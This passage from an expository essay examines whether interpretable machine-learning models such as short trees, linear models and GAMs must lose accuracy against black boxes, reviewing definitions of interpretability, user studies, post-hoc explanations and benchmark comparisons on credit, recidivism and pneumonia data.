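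For deeper networks, Frankle and Carbin, working with Dziugaite and Roy, had to reset the weights to their values from early in training instead of their original values. In 2020, Eran Malach and colleagues proved that a large enough random network contains an untrained subnetwork that does about as well as any given smaller network. But the proof only establishes that the subnetwork exists, and finding it can be computationally hard.

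In the lottery-ticket experiments, the larger class helped researchers find a good model that a much smaller class also contained. The smaller model still isn't interpretable, since nobody can follow 6.7 million weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make language models easier to interpret by training them with almost all weights set to zero. They could trace how these models performed some simple tasks, but at a given size the sparser models were less capable.

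### Programs written by language models

Language models have made it possible to search another readable class, short computer programs. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a method for this, FunSearch, in 2023. A language model writes many versions of a program, an automatic test scores each one, and the best go back into the prompt as examples for the next round. FunSearch looked for mathematical constructions, but the same procedure can look for programs that predict data.

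LLM-SR, which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues presented in 2024, uses a language model to search for scientific equations. The model proposes an equation as a short Python function with blanks for the constants, and a conventional optimizer fills in the values that best fit the data. Other researchers have used this kind of search to find programs that predict people's choices.

A language model may simply remember a famous equation, so in 2025 Shojaee and colleagues built LLM-SRBench, a benchmark of 239 problems designed to make recall less useful. The best system they tested recovered the correct equation in 31.5 percent of cases. Newer language models may well do better, but unlike GOSDT, this kind of search cannot prove that no better program exists.

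A one-line program can count yes answers, so it can express parity and the Monk 2 rule, which small trees cannot. The language model is a black box, but the hospital needs it only to find the program.

### A better search without a better model

In the three-term example, both classes contain a perfect model, so their approximation errors are equal. A method that must return a three-term formula may run out of time and return a poor one, while the deletion method quickly finds a perfect fit in the larger class. Given enough data, training in the larger class then produces the better model, but only because the optimization error is smaller.

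Such an advantage may be temporary, because the good readable model exists and a better algorithm may find it. The hardness proofs rule out only a method that is fast on every possible problem as the number of inputs grows, so a method could still succeed on one hospital's records. Optimal tree programs routinely solve problems that are hard in the worst case.

If a network outperforms a CART tree, the hospital can't tell whether small trees are too limited or CART missed a good one. An optimal search can help tell which. Suppose the best-fitting tree with ten leaves is wrong on 15 percent of several thousand training records, while the network is wrong on 10 percent of new patients. Then almost certainly no ten-leaf tree built on those inputs can match the network, and the hospital has to try different inputs or another kind of readable model.

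## What counts as interpretable

A limit of ten leaves is only one way to define which models people can read. Researchers use different definitions, and whether interpretable models as a group perform worse than black boxes depends on which models the definition includes.

Moving a single model across the boundary between interpretable and uninterpretable can reverse a result. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, trained models to predict which of 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. For each model, they took the quarter of houses it rated most likely to reach that price and measured the share that did. XGBoost, a boosting program, reached 85 percent. A random forest and a single decision tree each reached 78 percent, and every other model did slightly worse.

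Bell and colleagues count XGBoost as a black box, which puts the best black box ahead by seven points. But in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) mention gradient boosted trees, the kind of model XGBoost produces, as a class that researchers might simply declare interpretable. Classifying XGBoost that way would give the interpretable models the seven-point lead.

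### Three kinds of transparency

Few people would call hundreds of added trees readable, but saying why requires a definition. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three properties that people run together:

- Simulatability: a person can work through every step from the inputs to the prediction in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
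- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it always reaches a single best solution.

A model can have one of these properties without the others.

| Model | Can a person work through it? | Do its parts have a meaning? | Do people understand its training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, 5 inputs | Yes | Yes, if the inputs do | Yes |
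| Linear model, 5,000 inputs | No | Yes, if the inputs do | Yes |
| Short decision tree | Yes | Yes, if the inputs do | Yes, but CART may miss the best tree |
| GAM with 40 curves | Slowly | Yes, curve by curve | Depends on how it fits the curves |
| Short formula found by a search | Yes | Sometimes | Partly, without a guarantee |
| Large neural network | No | Mostly not | No |

Lipton concludes that neither linear models nor decision trees are interpretable by nature, since a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a very deep tree. Working through one case is also different from understanding the whole model. A tree with ten yes-or-no questions on every path has 1,023 questions and 1,024 leaves. A nurse could apply it to one patient in a minute, but would have to read all 1,023 questions to know what it predicts for every patient.

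Whether a model's parts have a meaning depends on the inputs as much as on the model class. *Interpretability in ML*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes two small decision trees for recognizing handwritten digits, both with the same number of nodes. One used readable inputs, such as the number of corners, and did badly. The other used the brightness of single pixels and got 50 percent of the images right. Its three questions are easy to follow, but it isn't clear why those pixels matter. Since both models were short trees, the loss of accuracy came from requiring readable inputs.

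Even a meaningful input can have a misleading weight. Lipton points out that a linear model may link vaccination to a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) show in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that the curves of a GAM have the same problem. They generated data from an example by Kovács (2022), in which the outcome depends directly on inputs 1, 5 and 6, and input 5 is roughly the square of input 3. A GAM given inputs 1, 5 and 6 had a typical error of 0.528, and one given inputs 1, 3 and 6 had an error of 0.539. Noise alone accounts for 0.5. The two models predict almost equally well, but their curves make different inputs look important. Each set of curves shows exactly how its model predicts, which may be enough for checking automated decisions but not for learning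 what causes the outcome.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) uses Lipton's categories to sort the methods in a large benchmark. It puts decision trees and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, under simulatability. Linear models and GAMs go under decomposability. K-nearest neighbors, which predicts a patient's outcome from the k most similar past patients, goes under algorithmic transparency.

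With k set to 1, k-nearest neighbors perfectly fits any labels, even random ones, on distinct records, so its capacity has no limit. If an understandable procedure is enough to make a model interpretable, then interpretable classes need not be small, and the argument from size loses its premise.

### Breiman's "simple" and Rudin's

Rudin thinks she and Breiman disagree partly because they mean different things by "simple". In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, she suggests that he meant linear models and CART trees, while she includes GAMs and optimized trees. She knows of no model in criminal justice or health care where a linear effect of age would be appropriate. For instance, the risk that someone will commit another crime should fall with age and then level off.

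Her reading is an inference, but Breiman's own words support it. He reported that biostatisticians he knew said doctors can interpret logistic regression but not fifty trees hooked together. Hoadley had told him of a counterexample, a Fair Isaac scorecard that did slightly better on test data than a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that the company's method was an exception.

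Breiman's comparisons show a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability if only linear models and CART trees count as interpretable. They don't settle whether the trade-off remains when GAMs and optimized trees also count, because he tested neither. But this broader definition includes models that are harder to read. Hoadley found that his models performed equally well with anywhere from 27 to 36 characteristics of a borrower, far more than some researchers think people can understand.

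### Limits and scores

Some business research limits interpretable models to about seven rules or nodes. INSEAD's *Does Making AI More Accurate Make It Harder to Understand?*, by Theodoros Evgeniou, François Candelon and David Martens, bases this number on cognitive load theory, which holds that people can keep only a few items in mind at once. It also reports that on almost 70 percent of nearly 100 data sets, a more explainable model could replace a black box without losing accuracy.

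Seven nodes is a strict limit, allowing a decision tree only three questions and four leaves. The nine-leaf tree that GOSDT found for Monk 2 has 17 nodes, so it would count as incomprehensible. The ties are more impressive because such small models achieved them, but the remaining 30 percent of data sets are harder to draw conclusions from, because a tree with ten questions might have tied on some of them too. The theory also concerns what people can hold in memory, which matters less when a nurse can read a checklist from a sheet of paper.

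Other researchers score interpretability instead of setting a limit. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, judged models by inspecting their visual output and ranked decision trees low, although Breiman had given trees an A+. Both grades may be fair, since a tree tuned for accuracy can grow too large for anyone to read. But giving an inaccurate kind of model a low interpretability score makes the trade-off look smaller, even though no model's accuracy has changed. Mathias Kraus, one of the researchers, also helped develop one of the GAM methods they favored, so scores from independent raters would be more convincing.

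*Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* asked 57 people to rate how much mental effort it took to read 144 curves. The number of peaks and troughs in a curve explained 86.4 percent of the variation in their ratings. That count is a usable scale for GAM curves, but it can't show whether a curve with four peaks is easier to read than a tree with four questions. Billa and colleagues think interpretability can't be compared consistently and objectively across such different classes. They use measures such as tree size and the number of inputs in a linear model, and compare the classes only on how well they predict.

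### Asking people which models they understand

Bell and colleagues tested people's understanding directly. Besides the house prices, they used the records of 1,044 Portuguese students to predict who would fail the final year of high school. They used an online platform to recruit 168 people working in education for the student problem and 168 in real estate for the housing problem.

Each participant saw one interpretable model and one black box, in random order. The interpretable model was either a decision tree with its diagram or a linear regression with its formula. The black box was a random forest, shown either without further explanation or with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input raised or lowered a particular prediction. Every display began with an overview of the model, including how important each input was overall.

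For each model, participants predicted the output for one student or house and named the input that most affected its output overall. They also rated how well they understood the model and how confusing they found it.

The results for interpretable models and black boxes did not differ significantly on either task. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real one, was 0.30 in both domains for predicting the output. It was 0.09 in education and 0.11 in housing for naming the most important input. Participants in both domains found the interpretable models significantly more confusing, and those in housing also felt they understood them less well.

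Some displays did make a difference. In housing, 71 of the 84 people who saw the linear formula named the right input. Among the 76 who saw the tree, no answer got more than 30 votes, so at most 39 percent were right. Many picked whatever was at the top of the diagram or at the end of a branch, although the instructions explained which inputs were important. The linear formula helped less with predicting a single output.

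Bell and colleagues conclude that people can understand what a model does without understanding how it works, as they do with a television. They also suspect that showing people less information helped the forest without SHAP, because too much confuses them.

These results count against the assumption that everyone can read a tree diagram correctly. They are weaker evidence that forests are as understandable as trees. Finding no significant difference doesn't establish that two models are equally clear, especially when each person answered only one question of each kind per model. The overview also showed the most important input, so the question about it tested whether people could read the display.

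The study also did not test the most accurate model. XGBoost had the seven-point lead in housing, but participants saw a random forest, which was no more precise than the decision tree.

Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, urge caution about such experiments because participants are usually not experts, have nothing at stake, and are seeing the model for the first time. Their confusion may wear off with practice. The point about expertise applies less to Bell and colleagues' study, because they chose people from the relevant professions. But a teacher who uses a tree every week may still read it much better than one who has seen it for ten minutes.

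The tasks also leave out some reasons for wanting an interpretable model. Power engineers in New York used a logistic regression to find errors in the data on manholes, which they could not have done just by being able to guess a random forest's output.

### Understanding a network after training

All these definitions classify models by their form. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) propose allowing any form of model and explaining its predictions after training. Their method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of one patient's record, obtains the trained model's prediction for each, and fits a small linear model to those predictions.

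This approach would remove the comparison that the argument from size depends on. So far, H_I has been a set of readable models within the full class H, fixed before training. If people can understand whatever network training produces, the hospital can search all of H and still get a model it understands. It would not have to restrict its search to a smaller class, so it would give up no accuracy.

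The effect of understanding a network depends on how complete the understanding is. A complete account of a network would make the same predictions as the network. If a person can follow that account, it is an interpretable model with the same risk, so the best interpretable model for that task is at least as good as the network. The larger class may still have helped in finding that model.

Neel Nanda and colleagues came close to this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They studied its weights and found that it treats each number as an angle and adds the angles. They checked their account by removing parts of the computation. The readable rule was known beforehand. Nobody has produced a comparable account of a whole large language model, although researchers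 have traced how some sparse ones do simple tasks.

Grote and Buchholz expect understanding of this kind to come in stages. First, an opaque model makes the breakthrough. Researchers then gradually learn which parts of it matter and build a simpler model that is almost as accurate. Grote and Buchholz admit that nobody has yet done this for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure.

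### Whether an approximate explanation is enough

Most explanations produced after a model is trained are far from complete. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) warns that most available methods are at best "locally reliable but globally misleading". Suppose a network's predicted risk stays flat until age 70 and then climbs. LIME would show that age makes no difference for a 50-year-old patient, and that each additional year adds risk for an 80-year-old. Each explanation is correct for patients of a similar age but wrong for the others.

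Rudin's more basic objection is that an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary. Suppose a network is wrong about 10 percent of patients, and a small tree used to explain it agrees with it on 90 percent. The tree's own error could be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent. If it is 10 percent or less, the hospital can use the tree and discard the network. If it is higher, and the hospital keeps the network, its staff are reading a different model from the one that makes the decisions.

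Defenders of explanation after training can fairly reply that the objection applies to a second model that imitates the first, but not to work like Nanda's, which examines the network's own weights and can test each claim by altering those weights. They can also reply that an exact display doesn't guarantee correct understanding, since some people misread the tree diagram. Lipton adds that people also explain their own decisions after the fact, and their explanations may not describe how their brains reached those decisions. This doesn't reassure him, because admissions officers have cited qualities such as leadership to disguise discrimination.

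Whether an approximation is good enough depends on what someone needs to find out. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, but only because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Anyone who reads a GAM's term for asthma can see the problem before the model is used. LIME's explanation for a patient without asthma might not mention asthma at all. With a black box, the hospital can switch the asthma entry in every record and see how the predictions change, but only if somebody thinks to check asthma.

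## Comparisons on tabular data

Once researchers have settled which models count as interpretable, they can train interpretable and black-box models on the same records and compare their errors on new cases. They have done this most often with tabular data, where each column already has a meaning, such as age or income. Rudin's claim is mainly about such data, so these comparisons bear on it directly. Many of them count how often the black box makes fewer errors, but the hospital also needs to know how many fewer.

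### Early comparisons

Robert Holte showed in 1993 how accurate very simple rules can be. His program, 1R, made a rule from each input alone and kept the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training data. Such a rule for the hospital might use only the number of earlier admissions. On 16 standard data sets, the rules were on average 5.7 percentage points less accurate than the pruned decision trees of a program called C4. Two data sets accounted for about half of that difference. The rule got 67.6 percent of positions right on a chess endgame and the tree 99.2 percent, while on soybean diseases the figures were 81.0 and 97.5 percent. On the other 14 data sets, the average gap was 3.1 points.

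A pruned tree can also be readable, so Holte was mostly comparing one interpretable class with a larger one. But later comparisons with black boxes have shown the same pattern of small gaps on most data sets and very large gaps on a few.

The statistician David Hand came to a similar conclusion in 2006. As *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recounts, he found that simple models often reach more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones on data from the UCI repository, a public collection that many of these studies use. Hand measured predictive power by how far a model reduces the error of always predicting the most common outcome. The simple model's share is

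(e₀ − e_simple) / (e₀ − e_complex),

where e₀ is the error without a model. If e₀ is 40 percent, the complex model's error is 10 percent and the simple model's is 13, the share is 27/30, or 90 percent. The simple model still makes 30 percent more mistakes, so Hand's result is compatible with a gap that matters.

In 2019, Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning for clinical prediction. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They also rated each of 282 comparisons for risk of bias, checking, for example, whether both methods had the same inputs and whether the validation was sound.

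In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference between machine learning and logistic regression was zero. In the 137 with a high risk, machine learning was ahead by 0.34 on a log-odds scale, which is equivalent to an AUC of about 0.81 when logistic regression has 0.75. Much of machine learning's apparent advantage in this literature may therefore come from unequal treatment of the two methods.

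The review doesn't rule out real differences, however. The 95 percent confidence interval around zero was ±0.18, which at an AUC of 0.75 allows a difference of about three points either way. The median study had only 1,250 patients, and at that size estimation error favors a small model class. Christodoulou and colleagues also counted single decision trees as machine learning, so their comparison wasn't strictly between black boxes and interpretable models.

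### How often black boxes win, and by how much

A team from INSEAD and the University of Antwerp compared interpretable models with black boxes on all 90 two-class data sets in the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection of real and simulated data. The interpretable models were decision trees, rule lists and logistic regressions with at most seven elements. The black boxes were random forests, support vector machines, neural networks with one hidden layer, and any tree, rule list or regression with more than 50 elements. The team tuned every model by cross-validation on three-quarters of the data and tested it on the rest.

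The best black box had the higher F1 score on 62 of the 90 data sets (68.9 percent). F1 combines the share of predicted cases that are real with the share of real cases that the model finds. The gap was small on most data sets, but the black box was far ahead on a few and the interpretable model was far ahead on a few others.

*Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by members of the same team, repeats their claim that almost 70 percent of the data sets required no sacrifice of accuracy. The article cites the journal study as its source. In that study, any higher score for the black box counts as a trade-off, and only 28 data sets, or 31 percent, had none. The article may be counting small losses on another 34 or so data sets as no loss. That may be reasonable, but the article gives no threshold. Someone may also have reversed the original figure,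 since the study found a trade-off in 69 percent of the data sets. Until the threshold is known, the journal's figure is the better one to use.

The limit of seven elements handicaps the interpretable models, and the team tested no GAMs. The team also picked the best model of each kind by its score on the test data, which favors the kind with more candidates, and there were up to six black boxes but only three interpretable models. If all nine models were 80 percent accurate and the test set had 100 cases, each measured accuracy would have a standard error of four points. The best of six would then beat the best of three by about 1.7 points on average if the errors were independent. They aren't, because all the models face the same test cases, so the true bias is smaller. It could still decide the winner on many data sets where the gap is small.

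The team also trained interpretable models to imitate the best black box. These imitations were slightly more accurate on average than interpretable models trained directly on the data, and the gain came from the data sets on which the black box had performed best. This fits Frosst and Hinton's result with soft decision trees. But the imitations were chosen from five kinds of model and the directly trained models from three, so part of the gain may again come from choosing among more candidates.

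The team also found that the gap was larger on data sets where a flat boundary separates the classes poorly, and smaller where more of the data was irrelevant to the outcome. The second finding agrees with the noise argument, but the team tested many properties on only 90 data sets, so some of the associations may be due to chance.

### Where extra complexity stops improving the fit

Semenova and colleagues studied the same question by enlarging a model class step by step. They used 52 data sets from the UCI repository, 38 for classification and 14 for regression. They fit increasingly deep decision trees to the classification sets and polynomials of increasing degree to the regression sets. At each step they recorded the lowest training error and the Rashomon ratio, which is the share of the class that fits almost as well as its best model.

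All 52 data sets gave a curve shaped like the Greek letter Γ. At first, enlarging the class lowered the error while the ratio stayed about the same or grew. After a turning point, the error hardly changed and the ratio fell. Semenova and colleagues call this turning point the Rashomon elbow and found that it is often a good place to stop enlarging the class.

The curves show that adding complexity to a tree or polynomial soon stops lowering the error. They don't cover forests or boosted ensembles, and averaging many trees can lower the error even when deepening a single tree no longer does, as in Breiman's comparisons.

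Semenova and colleagues also found in their experiments that different learning methods tended to perform about equally well when the Rashomon set was large. They therefore suggest running several standard methods before searching for an optimal readable model, which is much harder. If the methods perform about equally well, a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

### Generalized additive models and other interpretable methods

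Many older comparisons included only linear models and short trees as their interpretable models, which limits what they show about interpretable models in general. Kruschel and colleagues tested seven kinds of GAM against seven widely used models on 20 tabular data sets. They tuned all the models extensively, with 68,500 training runs in total, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data.

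The result counts against a strict trade-off, in which an interpretable model must lose, because on many of the data sets a generalized additive model (GAM) was competitive with the black-box models. It doesn't establish that a GAM will be competitive on a new data set. A GAM can represent at most a few interactions between inputs, so it will be less accurate than they are wherever the outcome depends on many interactions.

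Billa and colleagues ran a much larger benchmark of 16 interpretable methods on 216 real data sets in 2026. They included no black-box models, so their statement that modern interpretable methods can be competitive rests on comparisons among those methods. The benchmark does show how much the choice of interpretable model matters.

On the 137 data sets where the task was to predict a number, explainable boosting machines (EBMs) ranked first. An EBM is a GAM whose curves are fitted by boosting, usually with some pairwise terms. Symbolic regression was close behind, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Plain linear models ranked near the bottom. A study that uses linear regression to represent all interpretable models will therefore overstate how much predictive performance is lost by choosing an interpretable model for problems of this kind.

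On the 79 data sets with two classes, the EBM had a slight lead, naive Bayes did badly, and the other methods' results overlapped too much for Billa and colleagues to find a stable order. They also couldn't predict the best method from properties of the data such as its size or how much the classes overlap. A hospital predicting readmission therefore has to try several interpretable models.

Billa and colleagues also attribute an earlier result to unequal tuning. The developers of IGANN, a GAM built from small neural networks, had reported that it could outperform the EBM, but Billa and colleagues found the opposite. The earlier study's settings did not allow the EBM any pairwise terms.

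Pairwise terms raise accuracy but make a GAM harder to read, because they spread an input's effect over several plots. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes a compromise in which an input can have several curves, each for a different group of cases. In bike rental data, for example, the hour of the day has one curve for working days, with peaks at commuting times, and another for days off, with a single broad peak around midday. On those data, the new model closed 83 percent of the gap in error between a plain GAM and one with pairwise terms. On 24 data sets, it never did worse than a plain GAM, and it matched or beat an EBM with pairwise terms on more than half.

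To find the groups, the training procedure first fits a black box and looks for inputs that interact. It uses the black box only for this search, as in the methods that use boosted ensembles to speed up the search for small trees.

### Boosted trees and pretrained networks

For most of the past decade, the strongest black-box models for tabular data were boosted trees such as XGBoost, not neural networks. In 2025, Nick Erickson, Lennart Purucker and colleagues launched TabArena, a benchmark that its maintainers update as new methods appear. They selected 51 data sets from more than a thousand candidates and searched extensively for good settings for every method. In the launch results, tuned boosted trees and the best neural networks were close together at the top, the EBM was in the middle, and linear models were near the bottom.

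This is stronger evidence of a trade-off than the older comparisons, because the benchmark includes one of the best interpretable methods and evaluates it fairly. But TabArena's main ranking uses Elo ratings. A lead of 400 points means that a method should win on about ten data sets out of eleven, whether it wins by ten percentage points or by a tenth of one. The ranking therefore shows that boosted trees usually beat EBMs, but not by how much, which has to be read from the results for individual data sets.

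Pretrained networks are the newest competitors. TabPFN, by Noah Hollmann and colleagues, trains on millions of artificial tables before it sees real data. To make predictions for the hospital, it takes in the old records and the new patients together and outputs a probability for each new patient, without adjusting its weights further. Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it outperformed tuned boosted trees on data sets with up to 10,000 cases. In November 2025, its developers reported that a later version, TabPFN-2.5, beat XGBoost with default settings on every classification data set of up to that size in their comparison. This result provides little evidence about how it would perform against a well-tuned XGBoost.

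These networks cast doubt on one step in the noise argument. Semenova and colleagues reason that noisy labels make complex models overfit, so analysts choose simpler classes. But a pretrained network has already been trained on a vast number of small, noisy tables, so it can be very complex without overfitting as much as a network trained from scratch. Pretraining therefore reduces the shortfall of the larger class, much as the well-chosen penalty in the regression example let a model with 50 inputs do better than one with five even when data were scarce.

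Pretraining can't remove label noise, though, so noise still limits how much any network can gain over a GAM. Whether pretrained networks now outperform GAMs on noisy data therefore depends on small differences in performance, which the headline figures don't show. Hollmann and colleagues reported a normalized AUC of 0.952 for TabPFN and 0.822 for the best tuned competitor. Normalizing sets the worst method on each data set to 0 and the best to 1, so three models with AUCs of 0.800, 0.804 and 0.805 would score 0, 0.8 and 1, even though their AUCs differ by at most 0.005.

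If complex models consistently outperformed interpretable ones on noisy problems, that would refute the claim that they can't do better there, but not the weaker claim that the improvement is too small to justify using a model people can't interpret. Testing the weaker claim requires measuring the differences in error on credit, medical and similar data, with an explainable boosting machine (EBM) tuned as carefully as the neural network.

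### Testing whether a simple class contains an optimal model

Benchmarks rank trained models, but the argument from size also concerns the best model in each class. Cecil and Mentch (2025), in *Model Class Selection*, devised a statistical test of the hypothesis that the simple class contains a model with risk as low as that of any model in the classes compared. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the simple class has a higher approximation error than at least one of the others.

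Their main version uses ten-fold cross-validation. It trains a linear model and a random forest on nine-tenths of the cases, measures both losses on each remaining case, and repeats this until every case has served as a test case. If d is the average of the linear model's loss minus the forest's, and s is the standard deviation of those differences, the test statistic is

d / (s/√n),

where n is the number of cases. A large positive value means that the forest predicted better by more than chance would explain. At the 10 percent significance level the cutoff is 1.28, and at the 5 percent level it is 1.645.

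Cecil and Mentch applied the test to 16 data sets, using squared error for numerical outcomes and log loss for yes/no outcomes. Log loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

| Data set | Cases | Inputs | Test statistic | Linear class rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 9 | 14.92 | Yes |
| Computer processors | 209 | 36 | 14.00 | Yes |
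| Boston housing | 506 | 13 | 6.06 | Yes |
| Melting point | 274 | 1,143 | 5.86 | Yes |
| Car fuel use | 392 | 9 | 5.22 | Yes |
| Monks | 124 | 12 | 4.71 | Yes |
| Film popularity | 187 | 24 | 3.84 | Yes |
| Servo system | 167 | 11 | 3.43 | Yes |
| Abalone age | 4,177 | 10 | 1.64 | Yes |
| German credit | 1,000 | 49 | 1.35 | Yes |
| Bike sharing | 731 | 12 | −0.17 | No |
| Facebook posts | 499 | 15 | −3.65 | No |
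| Adult income | 30,162 | 96 | −4.72 | No |
| COMPAS recidivism | 6,172 | 9 | −7.87 | No |
| Telecom customers | 7,043 | 8 | −12.16 | No |
| Parkinson's disease | 5,875 | 21 | −20.96 | No |

The test rejected the linear class on 10 of the 16 datasets. The results for abalone and German credit are borderline, since their statistics exceed the 10 percent cutoff but fall just short of the 5 percent cutoff.

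The test assumes that training has found a linear model close to the best in its class, and a rejection is meaningful only if that is true. This is implausible for the melting-point data, where the model has 1,143 weights and there are only 274 cases. The trained model may be much worse than the best linear one, so the forest's lead could be due entirely to estimation error.

Rejecting linear models also does not rule out other interpretable classes. The 124 cases in the Monks data match the training set of an artificial problem whose true rule is that two particular attributes are equal or a third takes its first value. No linear model with one weight per attribute value can represent the equality properly, but the rule is easy to read. On concrete strength or fuel use, a GAM might have closed much of the gap. The same test could compare a GAM with a forest, but Cecil and Mentch did not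 report such a comparison on these data.

The six failures to reject need as much care, because failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't prove it. The gap may be too small to detect with the available data. On the bike-sharing data, where the statistic is close to zero, the linear model and the forest may be equally good, or there may be too few days to tell them apart.

On the other five data sets, the forest did clearly worse than the linear model. This result applies to the forest as trained, and Cecil and Mentch set the number of trees but describe no further tuning. Log loss also heavily penalizes forests whose probabilities are too extreme. If a patient comes back, a forest that gave this a probability of 1 percent has a loss of 4.6, while a model that gave it 30 percent has a loss of 1.2. With a cutoff of one half, both would wrongly predict that the patient would not come back. So a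 forest can be at least as accurate as logistic regression and still have a much higher log loss. This may explain the results for income, telecom customers and recidivism.

The Parkinson's result has a different weakness. Its 5,875 voice recordings come from only 42 people, but the test assumes the cases are independent.

Cecil and Mentch then added noise to four of the data sets where the test had found a gap. They flipped up to a quarter of the labels or, for numerical outcomes, added random error with a variance up to that of the outcome. With enough noise, the test detected the gap much less often. They take this to support the claim that simple models catch up as noise increases.

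For squared error, though, the test would lose power even if the gap stayed exactly the same. Let f and g be two fixed models and add independent noise ε to the outcome y. The difference between their losses on a case becomes

(y + ε − f)² − (y + ε − g)² = (y − f)² − (y − g)² + 2ε(g − f).

The last term averages zero, so it does not change the gap in risk. But it makes the differences vary more from case to case, which increases s and lowers the test statistic. If the gap is 1 and s is 10, a thousand cases give a statistic of 3.2. If noise raises s to 30, the statistic falls to 1.1 and the test no longer detects the gap. In the experiment the models were retrained on the noisy data, so the gap may have shrunk as well, but we can't tell by how much from the loss of power alone.

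Cecil and Mentch counted any improvement as a gap, but their framework also lets the user set a tolerance. With one, the hospital could test the margin claim directly by checking whether a forest is better by more than an amount that matters to it.

### Credit default

In 2018, FICO (formerly Fair Isaac, where Hoadley worked) released data on about 10,000 applicants for home-equity credit. The task was to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The company invited researchers to build black boxes and explain them. Rudin and colleagues instead submitted an interpretable model, and report that even scoring systems short enough to fit on a slide can match black boxes on these data.

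The figures suggest that interpretable and more powerful models are nearly tied in accuracy. The seven kinds of model in the credit-scoring example described earlier had test accuracies within five points of one another. INSEAD Knowledge describes a simple model for loan default that was just under 1 percent less accurate than an equivalent black box. With 2,000 test cases, the standard error of an accuracy near 73 percent is about one point, so a gap as small as the one in the loan-default example is hard to distinguish from chance on a single split.

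This result depends heavily on hand-made inputs. The 23 inputs include the number of months since the last missed payment and an overall risk score that already combines several markers. Credit analysts had spent decades working out such summaries, which leave little for a simple model to learn. The tie doesn't show how a simple model would compare with a network on the raw history of every transaction and payment, where the model would also have to find good summaries.

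### Recidivism

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news organization ProPublica published COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, along with whether they were arrested again within two years. About 45 percent were, so predicting that no one would be arrested again is right about 55 percent of the time.

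Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used these data in 2018 to compare COMPAS with models they trained themselves.

| Model | Inputs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | up to 137 | 65.4 |
| Logistic regression | 7 | 66.6 |
| Logistic regression | 2 (age and earlier convictions) | 66.8 |
| Non-linear support vector machine | 7 | 65.2 |

Elaine Angelino and colleagues found a rule list about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and for anyone with more than three.

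The tie with COMPAS is weak evidence that simple models match complex ones, though people often cite it as such. COMPAS is a black box because its formula is secret, and that formula may be quite simple. Its developers also did not fit it to data from Broward County, whereas Dressel and Farid fitted their models to those data. The support vector machine is a better comparison because it belongs to a far larger class than the two-input regression and used the same source of data. It was slightly less accurate than the regression.

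This supports Rudin's view for records of this kind. All the models are correct about two-thirds of the time, which suggests that the seven inputs don't contain much more information about future arrests. A larger model class might still predict better with more detailed records.

### Pneumonia and hospital readmission

In the 1990s, a research project on pneumonia compared models that predicted which patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. On one of its data sets, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, a gap that people expected from the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

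Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with GAMs. They used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients and added a second task, using nearly 4,000 inputs to predict readmission within 30 days for about 300,000 patients.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairwise terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
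| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

On pneumonia, the GAM with pairwise terms had the highest AUC of the five models. The test set contained fewer than 500 deaths, which gives each AUC a standard error of about one point, so the order of the top models could be due to chance. On readmission, where the test set was more than 20 times as large, the same GAM matched boosted trees, and logistic regression scored three points lower. Someone who had tried logistic regression as the only interpretable model would have concluded that interpretability reduces accuracy.

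Caruana and colleagues developed the pairwise GAM themselves and may have tuned it more carefully than its competitors. The readmission result is also weak evidence that the winning model is readable, because thousands of inputs can produce more curves than any doctor would inspect, even though each curve is easy to plot. A doctor can still look at the largest contributions to one patient's risk.

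The pneumonia data also contained the asthma error that Lipton describes. The 1990s team discovered it because it appeared among the readable rules that another program learned from the same data. They concluded that the neural network had probably learned the same error, and decided not to use the network on patients.

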